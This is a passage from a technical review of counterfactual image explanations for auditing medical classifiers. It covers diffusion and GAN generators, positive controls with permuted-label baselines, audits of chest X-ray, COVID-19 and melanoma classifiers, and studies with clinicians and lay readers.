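The dot experiment kept the realism constraint throughout. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, removed it in another test with a known answer, though their generators were diffusion models without a cycle-consistency constraint. In their synthetic dataset, Square, the label depends on the brightness of a small square. The background covers far more pixels, and its brightness correlates with the label in the training data, so the classifier learns to use the background instead.

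The paper's own method, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), changed the decision for every image, a validity of 100%. The faithfulness measure divides how often the images changed the dominant feature by how often that feature actually dominated the decision. SCE scored 104%, close to the ideal of 100%. Without the diffusion model that keeps the images realistic, validity fell to 48.5% and faithfulness to 55%. Only 41% of the changed decisions also changed in a copy of the classifier trained from a different starting point, compared with 96% when the diffusion model was used. This suggests that many of the images that still changed the decision were adversarial examples.

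Realism therefore helped but was not enough, and high validity gave almost no indication of whether the images showed the feature that mattered most. Removing the terms that keep changes few and local left validity at 100% but cut the faithfulness measure to 26%. DiME, an earlier diffusion method, changed 32% of the decisions on Square, but the background was never the dominant feature it changed. On tissue images in which all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another, DiME changed 93% of the decisions, with a faithfulness measure of 2.1%.

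These scores depend on the set-up. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) ran a newer version of the benchmark in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. A simulated expert identifies counterfactual images that change only the shortcut, and the classifier trains again on those images with their original labels. The gain is the share of the classifier's errors that this retraining removes. On Square, DiME's gain was 9.3% in the 2025 benchmark and 69.1% in the 2026 one. Another method, ACE, averaged 38.8% in 2026 with an equally large standard deviation across four runs, so a single run could have been misleading about its usefulness.

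The 2026 benchmark gives the gain more weight than measures computed from the generated images, because a meaningless change can score well on those measures if it also fools the other models used for checking. The benchmark also proposes a stricter way to count successes when a generator changes one feature at a time. An image counts only if the real classifier changes its decision and a new measurement of the image confirms that the intended feature moved in the requested direction. This excludes images in which the requested change never appeared, but other features may still have changed too.

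### A network with random weights

A method can also produce a convincing change for a network that has learned nothing. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* reports a test on everyday photographs using an AlexNet with random weights, whose gradients contained no useful information about any class. None of the generated images changed the AlexNet's decision to the target class, but five trained networks assigned between 14% and 23% of them to that class.

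The change came from a helper network, a separate classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks. To avoid noisy gradients, the method uses the helper's gradients and adjusts their direction to within 30 degrees of the gradient of the network being explained. When the researchers removed the helper, the trained networks assigned at most 4% of the images to the target class. The helper had been adding features of the target class that the random network had not learned.

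A discriminator could have a similar effect in a GAN. Kumar and colleagues' examples for the ordinary classifier are mildly reassuring, since the lungs hardly changed even though the discriminator rewarded changing them. But the researchers measured only the dot and the devices, and didn't train a generator for a classifier that had learned nothing.

The photograph study recommends discarding every image that fails to change the classifier's decision. This rule would have removed all the images for the random network, but it would help less with a classifier trained on permuted labels, because the images may well change its decision.

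### Clinical features as known targets

Dots and tags are easier to recognise than signs of disease, which are subtle and tend to occur together. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, built positive controls for clinical features of skin lesions and compared them with permuted-label classifiers. The study shows how to test faithfulness, but its generator has neither a discriminator nor a cycle-consistency term, so the results are not evidence of how well cycle-consistent GANs perform.

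The generator is a diffusion model trained on ISIC 2020, a public collection of skin lesion images. It takes as input one value for each of seven features, including the pigment network, pigmentation, vascular structures and a blue-whitish veil, from a checklist dermatologists use for melanoma. A separate model, here called the labelling model, supplied these values for the training images, so they are predictions rather than expert labels.

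To audit a classifier, Rahman and colleagues start from the seven values of a real lesion and raise one of them from 0 to 1, keeping the other six values, the starting noise and the intended colour fixed. They then record how much the classifier's logit (its output before conversion to a probability) changes. The images are new lesions generated from noise, not edits of a patient's photograph, and the classifier does not influence them. Every classifier receives the same images, and the explanation is the list of its logit changes for the seven values.

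The generator's colours needed correcting before the audit. In a test with 256 starting noises per set, about 80% of the images had an average colour outside the range that covers 99% of real images. The average colour of the starting noise largely determined that of the finished image, so adjusting the noise to match real colours cut this share to between 7% and 13%. The correction mattered because changing only the intended colour moved the melanoma classifiers' logits by 0.84 to 2.49 on average.

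### A positive control that failed

Rahman and colleagues trained their first positive controls to separate the images in the top quarter for one feature from those in the bottom quarter. They decided in advance that a control would pass if the target feature's knob produced the largest positive and statistically significant response from at least three of four starting points. The control for pigmentation passed from all four, and the control for blue-whitish veil failed from all four.

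The problem was the control's training data. Blue-whitish veil is so rare that only 41 of 33,126 images had a value of 0.5 or more, so the top and bottom quarters differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil, compared with 1.22 in vascular structures and 1.12 in pigment network. The classifier had probably learned these other differences. In the audit, the vascular and pigmentation knobs each moved its logit by 4.9, while the veil knob moved it by only 1.2.

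A rival method, TCAV, passed this control. It finds a direction in the classifier's internal activations that separates images with a feature from random images, then measures how sensitive the output is to that direction. Its example images relied on the same faulty veil labels as the classifier's training images, so this result was circular. When a control is confounded, a method can fail despite describing the classifier correctly, or pass while repeating the error in the labels.

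Rahman and colleagues then built matched controls by pairing each image that had a high value for the target feature with one that had a low value, similar values for the other six features and the same melanoma label. The pairs differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the target and by at most 0.158 in anything else the labelling model measured. They did this for the four features whose knobs worked best and trained four classifiers for each. All 16 passed, whereas TCAV recovered the target for 11.

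The knob values and the controls' labels both came from the labelling model, so an error in that model could have made them agree. The researchers therefore repeated the test with labels from another model, here called the checking model, trained separately on expert labels. All 12 controls for pigment network, vascular structures and pigmentation passed from every starting point. For regression structures, the signs that part of a lesion has receded, they found 37 suitable pairs, below the minimum of 50 they had set.

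The four classifiers for each feature share the same training pairs, so the 12 passes are not independent, and Rahman and colleagues count them as support for three features. The two models also learned from the same expert-labelled images, so they may share some errors. Pairs matched using one model's labels still differed in other features by up to 0.90 standard deviations when measured with the other model.

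### Significant results from shuffled labels

The original permuted-label classifier seemed to confirm the audit only when responses were compared in logits. Its largest response was 0.091 logits, compared with a median of 3.99 for the melanoma classifiers. But its outputs also varied much less, with a standard deviation on real images of 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers. Relative to these standard deviations, its response was about half as large as theirs, well above the limit of a quarter that the researchers had set for the comparison in logits.

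They trained 17 more permuted-label classifiers, for a total of 18, and found that the audit can easily produce a finding when there is nothing to find. The significance test flagged a positive response in 13% of the combinations of classifier, knob and starting point. It treats each generated sequence as separate evidence, so with enough sequences it can detect even a small, consistent response, which may be real without reflecting anything the classifier learned about melanoma. Under the passing rule for positive controls, 4 of the 18 would have counted as pigmentation detectors and one as a pigment-network detector.

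A better measure, which Rahman and colleagues devised after seeing these results, is the standardised margin:

margin = (response to the target's knob − largest response to any other knob) / standard deviation of the classifier's logits on real images

If the target's knob moves the logit by 5, the next strongest knob moves it by 2 and the logits have a standard deviation of 2, the margin is (5 − 2) / 2 = 1.5. The subtraction penalises a classifier that responds to everything, and the division removes differences in output scale. They calculated the margin for both starting points based on real lesions and kept the smaller value.

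| Feature | Controls passed, labelling model | Controls passed, checking model | Controls with a margin above every permuted-label classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment network | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 |
| Vascular structures | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 |
| Pigmentation | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| Regression structures | 4 of 4 | Too few pairs | Margins near 0 (−0.06 to 0.04) |

The four regression controls passed the original rule only by small margins, because another knob moved them about as much as the regression knob did. The result of "16 of 16" therefore overstates how well the audit identified that feature.

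The permuted-label classifiers are also a baseline for real melanoma classifiers. Raising pigmentation increased the melanoma logit of all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020 and all six trained on another collection, HAM10000. After adjustment for scale, the average response of the six main ISIC classifiers was about four times that of the permuted-label classifiers, and five of the six exceeded the permuted-label 95th percentile. With only 18 permuted-label classifiers, the smallest possible p-value is 0.053. The response to regression structures mostly disappeared in the HAM10000 classifiers.

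### One knob, several changes

Even the four best knobs change more than their own feature. According to the checking model, the pigmentation knob raised pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and blue-whitish veil by 7.2. It still qualified as the pigmentation knob because no other knob raised pigmentation more. When a classifier responds to this knob, it is therefore responding to everything the knob changes, not to pigmentation alone.

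Rahman and colleagues separated the contributions by relating the change in each melanoma classifier's logit to the measured changes in all seven features and in colour. Veil accounted for only 3% to 18% of the response to the pigmentation knob, even though the knob changed veil substantially. The vascular knob had almost no overall effect on the logit in most classifiers. The vascular change itself raised the logit by 0.40 to 1.25, but the knob also reduced other features, which lowered the logit by 0.12 to 0.77. A reader of the original audit would have concluded that most of these classifiers ignore blood vessels. The estimates are rough, because the measured changes explained only 10% to 29% of the variation in the logits.

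A simple regression on real images, without a generator, also identified the target of all 16 matched controls. But it ranked vascular structures as the most important feature for all six melanoma classifiers, whereas the audit had ranked pigmentation and regression structures higher. Correlation between features is the main source of error in such a regression, and matching removes most of it. Melanoma classifiers learn from images in which the features occur together, so a method can pass the matched controls and still misjudge which features those classifiers rely on.

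The same problem would arise in testing a cycle-consistent GAN on the tube example. If researchers trained both the classifier and the generator on films balanced for tubes, training would not push the generator to change the tubes, and it might pass only because of this. In a stricter test, they would train the classifier on the balanced films and the generator on the hospital's original mix, then count how often tubes appear or disappear.

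## Audits of medical classifiers and follow-up measurements

Auditors try to find out which features a classifier uses when nobody knows them in advance. They generate counterfactual images, look for recurring changes and infer that the classifier responds to them. But Kelly and colleagues point out that a change can also come from what the generator has learned about images in general, or from artefacts of the optimisation. An audit's findings are therefore hypotheses until someone tests them without the generator, ideally by changing the features in real images and running the classifier again.

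### Heart width and the costophrenic angle

Singla and colleagues based two measurements on the clinical definitions of the diseases. For an enlarged heart, they used the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the greatest inner width of the chest. A ratio above 0.5 indicates an enlarged heart. They calculated the ratio from the outlines their segmentation network draws around the heart and lungs.

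The natural measurement for effusion is the costophrenic angle, the sharp angle between the diaphragm and ribs that fluid blunts. Measuring it requires an expert to mark three points on every film, so the researchers instead trained a detector to score how healthy the area around the angle looks, from 0 to 1.

They applied both measurements to films that the classifier scored below 0.2 (negative) or above 0.8 (positive), and to counterfactual images that had moved from one group to the other.

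| Average | Real negative films | Negative films made positive | Real positive films | Positive films made negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiothoracic ratio | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Score for a healthy costophrenic angle | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

They compared each film with its own counterfactual image and report that the ratio rose by 0.03 on average when the decision became positive and fell by 0.14 when it became negative. The score for a healthy angle fell by 0.13 when the decision became positive and rose by 0.19 when it became negative. All four changes go in the direction a radiologist would expect, with p-values below 0.0001. The 95% confidence interval published for the change of 0.19 runs from 0.09 to 0.18, which excludes the average. This means the statistics contain at least one error, though the directions of the changes are not in much doubt.

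Singla and colleagues conclude that the classifier uses clinically relevant information. But they measured how the generator changes the heart when it has to produce an image with a new score, which doesn't show whether changing only the heart would change the score. Suppose the classifier detected enlarged hearts from fluid in the lung tissue, which often accompanies them. The films in the top score bins would still show wide hearts, so training against the discriminator would still lead the generator to widen them.

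If the generator only imitated the target group, the average ratio in the altered films would match that group's average. Instead, films made negative averaged 0.42, below the real negative films, and films made positive averaged only 0.50, well below the real positive films. The low ratio in the films made negative may have occurred because the requested score was exactly 0, while the comparison group includes every film scoring below 0.2. The result for the films made positive would fit a classifier that switches its decision at a ratio of about 0.5.

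But the results vary too much for such a simple rule to be likely. The increase of 0.03 had a standard deviation of 0.07. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, the ratio didn't rise in about a third of these films, even though the classifier went from a confident negative to a confident positive. Some of these cases may be measurement errors. In the others, something besides the width of the heart must have changed the decision.

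The ratio is also not a fully independent measurement, because the segmentation network that outlines the heart was part of the training loss. This overlap is a limited problem, since that part of the loss applied only to the reconstructions and training never directly rewarded a particular heart width in the counterfactual image. A more practical concern is that a network trained on a few hundred real films may misplace the edges of a generated heart.

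The costophrenic angle detector was not used to train the generator. But its healthy examples came from films reported as showing clear lungs, so it may respond to clear lung near the angle as well as to the angle itself.

A direct test would be to stretch or narrow the heart in real X-rays and record the classifier's output. Another would be to compare the classifier's outputs on real X-rays that have different cardiothoracic ratios but the same other findings. Singla and colleagues report neither test.

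### Removing pixels and pacemakers

Two of their other experiments do run the classifier on edited real films. In the deletion test, they generated a confidently negative and a confidently positive version of each film and used the difference between them as a map of important pixels. They then removed increasing numbers of the highest-ranked pixels from the original film, filling the gaps from the surrounding tissue and rerunning the classifier each time. If the map marks what the classifier uses, the score should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve of score against pixels removed. Over 500 films, the area was smaller for the difference maps than for the gradient-based saliency maps tested.

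This is evidence about location only. A map that covers the heart would score well whether the classifier relied on the heart's width, its brightness or a wire lying across it. A map can also include irrelevant changes with little effect on its score, as long as they rank below the relevant ones. Singla and colleagues add that the images look less like X-rays as more pixels disappear, and that the classifier behaves inconsistently on such images. They take the low areas under the curve to show that all the methods find the important regions.

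In the pacemaker test described earlier, pacemakers often vanished from the counterfactual images, but removing them from real films hardly changed the classifier's score. Someone relying on the counterfactual images alone could have wrongly concluded that the classifier depended heavily on pacemakers. However, the test used only films the classifier had already labelled positive, and the small average change can hide larger effects in a few films.

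### COVID-19 classifiers and the edges of the film

A CycleGAN trained without a classifier can still help an audit if auditors use its images only to get ideas for what to test. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) used one this way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), describes the experiments in detail.

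Many early COVID-19 classifiers learned from positive films from one source and negative films from another, so any difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering, predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues trained classifiers on such data and found an AUC above 0.99 on new films from the same sources but no higher than 0.76 on films from other hospitals.

To look for the cause, they trained a CycleGAN to turn positive films into negative ones and back. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which may be a real sign of COVID-19, but also the letters that mark the patient's left or right side and the brightness along the edges of the film. These changes don't show what the classifier uses, because the CycleGAN was trained without it. The evidence about the classifier came from its saliency maps, which also highlighted the letters, along with the corners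 of some films.

The researchers then swapped the side markers between a real positive film and a real negative film, and compared the effect with that of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. They report the classifier's output as log odds, where 0 means a probability of 50%.

| Edit to a real film | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability of COVID-19 before | Probability of COVID-19 after |
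|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film given the negative film's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative film given the positive film's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 49.8% |
| Negative film with the shoulders moved to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% |

Judging by the published p-values, none of the random swaps affected the positive film as much as the marker did, and only about four had as large an effect as the marker on the negative film. The markers clearly influence this classifier. But none of the three edits moved the probability across 50%, so the classifier must use other features as well. Because these are individual films, they show that the classifier depends on the markers but not how strongly it does so across the dataset.

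In this design, the CycleGAN only has to produce candidates, and a false one does little harm if someone later tests it on real films.

### Five melanoma classifiers

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, audits five skin cancer classifiers with a generator whose training includes the classifier. A journal published the work in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. Two of the classifiers, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, came from publicly available phone apps. DeepDerm and ModelDerm came from academic research, and the fifth imitated the winner of a 2020 competition.

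The researchers trained a separate generator for each classifier on each of two image collections, ten in all, with identical settings. One collection contained dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying instrument that shows structures below the skin's surface. The other contained ordinary clinical photographs.

They modified Singla and colleagues' 2019 explainer by no longer giving the discriminator the score bin. This was meant to stop the discriminator from rewarding features that are common in a bin but that the classifier ignores. They write that the new version changes attributes only when doing so affects the classifier's output.

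That is probably too strong, because a discriminator can often work out the bin from the image. In the invented example with tubes, the opacity reveals the bin. Suppose training picks the original film and the requested class independently at random. Then only half of a faithful generator's films with the opacity will have a tube, compared with 80% of the real ones. With GANterfactual's form of the loss, the generator's adversarial loss is about 0.10 above the minimum whether or not the discriminator receives the bin. Leaving out the bin should help more when the feature the classifier uses is hard to see.

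DeGrave and colleagues also reduced the weight of the cycle-consistency term from 100 to 3. They chose this value by eye so that the changes would be visible while the images still resembled the originals. However, a lower weight leaves the generator freer to make unnecessary changes.

For each original, the generator produced one image meant to be classified as benign and one meant to be classified as malignant. The dermatologists compared these two images with each other, so any change the generator makes to every image, such as a slight blur, cancels out. The researchers discarded pairs that didn't fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold, and the dermatologists rejected those with visible artefacts. An original stayed in the study only if its pairs passed for all five classifiers. This left 100 dermoscopic images and 92 clinical photographs.

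Two dermatologists examined the pairs independently and in random order, without knowing which classifier a pair belonged to or which image that classifier had scored as malignant. They recorded which image looked more like melanoma and then described every difference they noticed. They used their own words for the first 100 pairs. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs, which the dermatologists could still add to.

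The most common difference was darker pigmentation of the lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs. Several other differences also match what dermatologists look for, including an atypical pigment network, more colours and a blue-white veil. The background skin differed too. More pronounced skin grooves were associated with benign images for Scanoma and ModelDerm, while the effects of hair and brown spots varied by classifier or image type. In the clinical photographs, darker background skin was consistently associated with malignant images. This difference was most prominent for the competition classifier, which was trained only on images of light skin. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell from the images whether it reflected skin tone or lighting, and consider both possibilities concerning.

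The comparison between classifiers provides some of the study's best evidence that the images depend on the classifier. The generators had the same design and training images, as in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, yet a pinker background was associated with benign images for DeepDerm and malignant ones for Scanoma. Darker lesions were usually associated with malignant predictions, but for ModelDerm they were associated with benign predictions on dermoscopic images, a type it had never trained on. Where all five classifiers agree, as with darker background skin, this comparison can't rule out an influence from the generators' training images.

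The researchers tested the effect of colour without the generator by digitally shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and running the classifiers again. Pinker images again received more benign predictions from DeepDerm and more malignant ones from Scanoma. This confirms that colour balance affects these classifiers in the direction that the counterfactual images had suggested. Rahman and colleagues later found that colour alone changed the output of melanoma classifiers, which is consistent with this result.

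The test also shows that how often dermatologists note a difference is a poor guide to its importance. They noted a pinker background most often for the competition classifier, in 42% of pairs, but the largest change in output was a drop of 0.17 for DeepDerm. DeGrave and colleagues had expected such mismatches, because the count also depends on how noticeable the change is and how many images it applies to.

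The other features have no comparable confirmation because, according to the researchers, no existing method could reliably add or remove a feature such as a pigment network without altering anything else. When they retrained generators, the same attributes changed again. This makes a random accident of training unlikely, but retraining would also reproduce a bias that comes from the images.

Some features can be changed on the patient rather than in the image. DeGrave's thesis describes a study in which other researchers applied gentian violet, a dye used for surgical markings, to the skin and compared a classifier's output before and after. The classifier, which was approved for sale in Europe, relied partly on the markings.

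### Attributes that may only be confounders

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, change one attribute at a time, much as *DISSECT* does with its knobs. Their method, StylEx, builds on StyleGAN, an image generator whose internal controls often correspond to separate visible properties. They first train an encoder E and a generator G to redraw each original image x, with the objective

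L = L_adv + 0.1 L_rec + 0.1 L_cls

The adversarial loss L_adv is again the realism constraint. L_rec compares x with the redrawn image G(E(x)), both pixel by pixel and through the features of another network. The classifier term is

L_cls = KL(f(x) ‖ f(G(E(x))))

and penalises the generator if the classifier gives the redrawn image a different score. This is almost the opposite of its role in GANterfactual, where it rewards a changed decision. Here it pushes the generator to keep the details the classifier needs. If an effusion classifier relied on a marker in the corner, for example, a generator that dropped the marker would incur a penalty. The objective has a self-reconstruction term but no cycle-consistency term, because the generator doesn't learn to change the decision at all during training.

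Lang and colleagues then searched for the changes among the generator's 5,952 controls. They discarded the first 2,048, which tended to cause coarse and unrealistic changes. They moved each of the others up and down by four standard deviations in 1,000 images and recorded how often the classifier's output changed by more than 0.15. A control generally qualified if this happened in about 10% of the images of both classes or 20% of one class, and if its effect had a consistent direction.

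This procedure measures the classifier's response to each attribute separately, which the other audits do only in their follow-up tests. In the tube example, a control would qualify if it added the tube and the opacity together or combined a visible change with an invisible pattern, but not if it only added a tube. The measurements use only generated images, so they can't replace a test on real ones.

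Lang and colleagues applied the method to eight tasks using chest X-rays and photographs of the retina and the outside of the eye. They wanted classifiers with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more, but four of the eight scored lower, with the lowest at 0.70. Some tasks served as positive controls because doctors already know the signs. For cataracts, the method found spokes of clouding in the lens and a dimmer red reflection from the retina. For abnormal chest X-rays, it found an enlarged left side of the heart and a wider space between the lungs.

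It also found attributes that had little to do with disease. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin and the predicted probability that the patient was female, and low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age. Darker chest X-rays were more likely to be classified as abnormal, perhaps because the portable machines used at the bedside of very ill patients vary more in exposure.

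A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists discussed what each attribute might mean. Lang and colleagues stress that the method was not designed to assess causality, and that an attribute may reflect how a hospital collected its images or who its patients were. If the classifier responds to eyeliner, the image explains the classifier correctly, even though eyeliner is not a sign of low haemoglobin.

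The panel's explanations were hypotheses, and it formed some of them after seeing unexpected results. For example, a higher collarbone, which is typical of bedside films, lowered the predicted probability that a patient was Black. The panel had expected the opposite because Black patients go to hospital more often. It then noted that bedside films were more common among the White patients in this dataset. An explanation that could fit either result needs a further test, such as repeating the analysis separately for bedside and standing films.

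In one case, the researchers checked an unexpected result against the data. A thicker pale ring around the cornea, which is typical of older people, lowered the predicted probability of poorly controlled diabetes, even though blood sugar tends to rise with age. The images came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained may have been unusually healthy. Plots of blood sugar and diabetic eye disease by age supported this explanation of why the ring is a useful clue in this dataset, but they did not test whether the classifier uses it.

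The panel also discussed only 15 of the 42 attributes that had passed the automatic selection. An expert in each field chose them beforehand, partly by whether the change looked physiologically plausible. This screening saves time, but it could remove the attributes that would reveal an unexpected shortcut or an error by the generator.

### Changing a chosen feature

Some recent audits change a suspected shortcut in the image and measure the classifier's response. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) changes the view, the position from which the X-ray was taken. It tests effusion classifiers trained at ten levels of association between view and disease, from 0.50 to 0.95. A generator produces the same chest in a different view for every test film, and the audit compares the classifier's output on the original, the changed film and a control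 image. The control is needed because passing a film through a generator may by itself shift the classifier's score.

Accuracy measures had not shown that the classifiers relied on the view, but the comparison did. Adding films with a changed view to the training data reduced this reliance without making the classifiers worse at detecting effusion. For this second experiment, the researchers used a different generator for the audit than for the training data. Otherwise, a classifier might have seemed more robust only because it had adapted to one generator's images.

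*RoentMod* (2025) also modifies chest X-rays to identify and correct shortcuts, and reports that earlier text-guided tools hallucinate features and lack evaluation by radiologists. In pathology, *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) uses diffusion models to explain classifiers.

Choosing the feature in advance makes the result easier to interpret, but the audit will miss shortcuts that nobody suspects. The generator may also change more than the chosen feature. A chest X-ray taken from the front makes the heart look larger than one taken from the back, so even a perfect change of view alters the cardiothoracic ratio. If the classifier's output changes, the cause may be the apparent size of the heart.

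## Studies with clinicians and lay readers

In the audits, experts used counterfactual images to form hypotheses about a classifier. Other studies test whether such images help readers understand a classifier. Singla and colleagues relied on radiology residents' own reports of whether they understood it, while Mertes and colleagues tested whether lay people could predict what a classifier would do.

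### Radiology residents and an enlarged heart

Singla and colleagues surveyed twelve radiology residents online, each with at least a year of radiology training. The residents looked at six chest X-rays: two that the classifier scored as clearly positive for an enlarged heart, two near the middle and two clearly negative. For each X-ray, they gave their own diagnosis and then saw the classifier's decision without an explanation. They then saw three explanations in random order: a saliency map, a video that switched between a CycleGAN's negative and positive versions of the X-ray, and a video from Singla and colleagues' own explainer, in which the X-ray changed gradually. The residents rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 5, so each average comes from 72 ratings.

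| Statement | No explanation | Saliency map | CycleGAN | Singla and colleagues' explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understand how the system reached its decision | 3.14 | 3.31 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| The changes are related to an enlarged heart | – | – | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| The images look like a chest X-ray | – | – | 4.55 | 4.24 |
| The images look like the same patient | – | – | 4.51 | 4.14 |

Only the gradual video improved reported understanding significantly over no explanation (p = 0.018). It did not differ significantly from the saliency map or the CycleGAN, so the study doesn't establish that it was the clearest of the three. The tests also treat the 72 ratings as independent although they came from 12 people, which makes the p-values a rough guide at best. When the residents had to choose the most helpful explanation, 57% of the responses favoured the gradual video. (A table in the paper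 lists 0.24 instead, but 57% fits the published test statistic much better.)

The residents found the CycleGAN's images more realistic but less related to the disease, which agrees with its better FID and lower validity. In 23 responses they wrote that they could hardly see any change, which probably raised the CycleGAN's realism rating.

In 23 responses about the condition without an explanation, residents linked their understanding to the decision being correct, or assumed that the classifier compares the width of the heart with the width of the chest, as they would. Reported understanding therefore depends partly on whether the classifier agrees with the reader. A video of a growing heart would reinforce the residents' assumption even if the classifier ignored the heart's width.

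Some residents also noticed changes in density or in windowing, the display setting that controls brightness and contrast, and objected that these are unrelated to heart size. Such remarks appeared in 17 responses about the CycleGAN and 17 about Singla and colleagues' explainer. Singla and colleagues suggest that the classifier may use these features as shortcuts, and say this needs closer analysis.

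The training films are at least as likely an explanation for the equal counts. The CycleGAN's objective had no classifier term, but both generators learned from films grouped by the classifier's score. If high-scoring films tend to differ in exposure, perhaps because sicker patients have their X-rays taken at the bedside, either discriminator would reward a generator for copying that difference. Changing the density of real films and rerunning the classifier would help distinguish the two explanations.

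### Lay readers predicting the decision

Mertes and colleagues recruited participants online and analysed data from 118 people, only eight of whom had experience in health care. To explain the pneumonia classifier, each person was shown either GANterfactual's images or one of two kinds of saliency map, LIME or LRP. LIME highlights the patches of an image that matter most in a simple model fitted to imitate the classifier. LRP traces the classifier's output back through its layers to the pixels.

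The test used 12 X-rays, and the classifier was wrong about half of them. Participants moved a slider that blended the original X-ray into the counterfactual image or the map. They first gave their own diagnosis, because people in a pilot study had tended to project their reasoning onto the classifier. They then predicted the classifier's decision and learned whether they were right before seeing the next X-ray.

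The group with counterfactual images predicted the classifier's decisions more accurately than the groups with saliency maps, by 1.47 standard deviations compared with LRP and 1.55 compared with LIME. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the average person in this group did better than about 93% of the people who saw maps. The group was also more satisfied with the explanations, by 0.70 and 0.64 standard deviations. Their confidence was higher only for the predictions they got right, which is encouraging. No group worked without an explanation, so these are advantages over saliency maps only.

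The direction of change in a counterfactual image reveals the classifier's decision. The image always moves towards the class the classifier did not choose, so if the lungs clear as the slider moves, the classifier must have chosen pneumonia. Participants could work this out from the feedback after the first few films. If a generator printed a white square on every film classified as pneumonia and a black square on every film classified as normal, participants would soon be able to predict the decisions nearly perfectly without learning anything about the classifier's reasons. The maps did not reveal the decision in this way. They tended to highlight the same parts of the lung for both decisions, and Mertes and colleagues had left out the values that counted against a decision because these confused people in the pilot study.

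After the 12 films, participants also described in their own words what the classifier bases its predictions on, a measure that is harder to dismiss. Annotators gave full marks to descriptions that linked pneumonia predictions to cloudiness or shadows and healthy predictions to clarity. The group with counterfactual images again did better, scoring 0.85 standard deviations higher than the LRP group and 0.66 higher than the LIME group. People who saw LRP or LIME maps often named organs or regions instead, such as the abdomen or the spine.

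These answers show that the images conveyed more than a direction. But the annotators counted cloudiness as correct because it defines the label in the training data, and nobody checked separately that this classifier relies on it. If the classifier had learned to use a marker in the corner of the X-ray while the generator removed cloudiness from the lungs, the annotators would still have counted "cloudiness" as correct. A stricter test would remove the explanations and ask participants to predict the classifier's decisions on new X-rays, including some where cloudiness and a suspected shortcut would lead to different predictions.

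The group shown counterfactual images trusted the classifier significantly more than the LRP group did, but not significantly more than the LIME group did (p = 0.07). Mertes and colleagues conclude that the LIME group's trust may not have been justified, because its members were much worse than the counterfactual group at predicting the classifier's decisions.

Researchers can also measure trust by what people do. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) recorded how often people relied on an AI's advice, in a task without medical images. Ordinary counterfactual explanations, which name a single alternative, did not significantly increase reliance compared with no explanation. Explanations that gave a range of values did increase it, but only when participants could see all the information the AI used.

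### Confidence in correct and false predictions

An explanation should make a doctor more confident when the classifier is right and less confident when it is wrong. In *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations do this, using a method without a discriminator or cycle-consistency constraint. Cohen had also led the study in which CycleGANs added and removed tumours.

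The method needs only an autoencoder and a differentiable classifier, trained separately. If E is the encoder, G the decoder and z = E(x) the code of the film x, the altered image is

x′ = G(z + λ · ∂f(G(z))/∂z)

The derivative gives the direction in which a small change to the code raises the classifier's score fastest. A positive λ exaggerates the features that raise the score, and a negative λ reduces them. Images drawn at a series of λ values form the frames of a short video.

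This method uses the same gradient search that produces adversarial examples, but it changes the code instead of the pixels. The code has 4,608 numbers for a film of 50,176 pixels, so the decoder can produce little fine-grained noise. When the code was larger, the changes became spotty and no longer clearly altered the disease. When it was too small, the ribs and other fine structures disappeared.

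The decoder also loses information that the classifier uses. Redrawing films without any shift lowered the classifier's score by 0.12 on average when the disease was present and by 0.04 when it was absent. The videos can't show the role of anything the decoder fails to draw.

Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, assessed 240 positive predictions, half of them false, covering six findings. They saw each image once with three gradient-based saliency maps and once with the video and a map made from it, and rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

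With the video, the radiologists' confidence in correct predictions rose by 0.15 points (p = 0.01). Their confidence in false predictions rose by 0.04 points, which was not significant. Cohen and colleagues had expected it to fall and raise the possibility of overconfidence, though some of the reference labels may have been wrong. The two changes differ by 0.11 points, with a standard error of about 0.09 if the 240 ratings of each kind are independent, so the study doesn't show that the videos helped the radiologists tell correct predictions from false ones.

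The results varied by finding. According to *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short report on the same experiment, confidence in predictions of a mass rose by 0.25 when they were correct and fell by 0.15 when they were false. In some cases the images helped because they showed something medically wrong. The classifier sometimes mistook an implanted port for a mass, and the error was visible because the port shrank in the video. One radiologist also came to suspect that the classifier predicted a collapsed lung from the chest tube used to treat it.

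### Telling generated images from real ones

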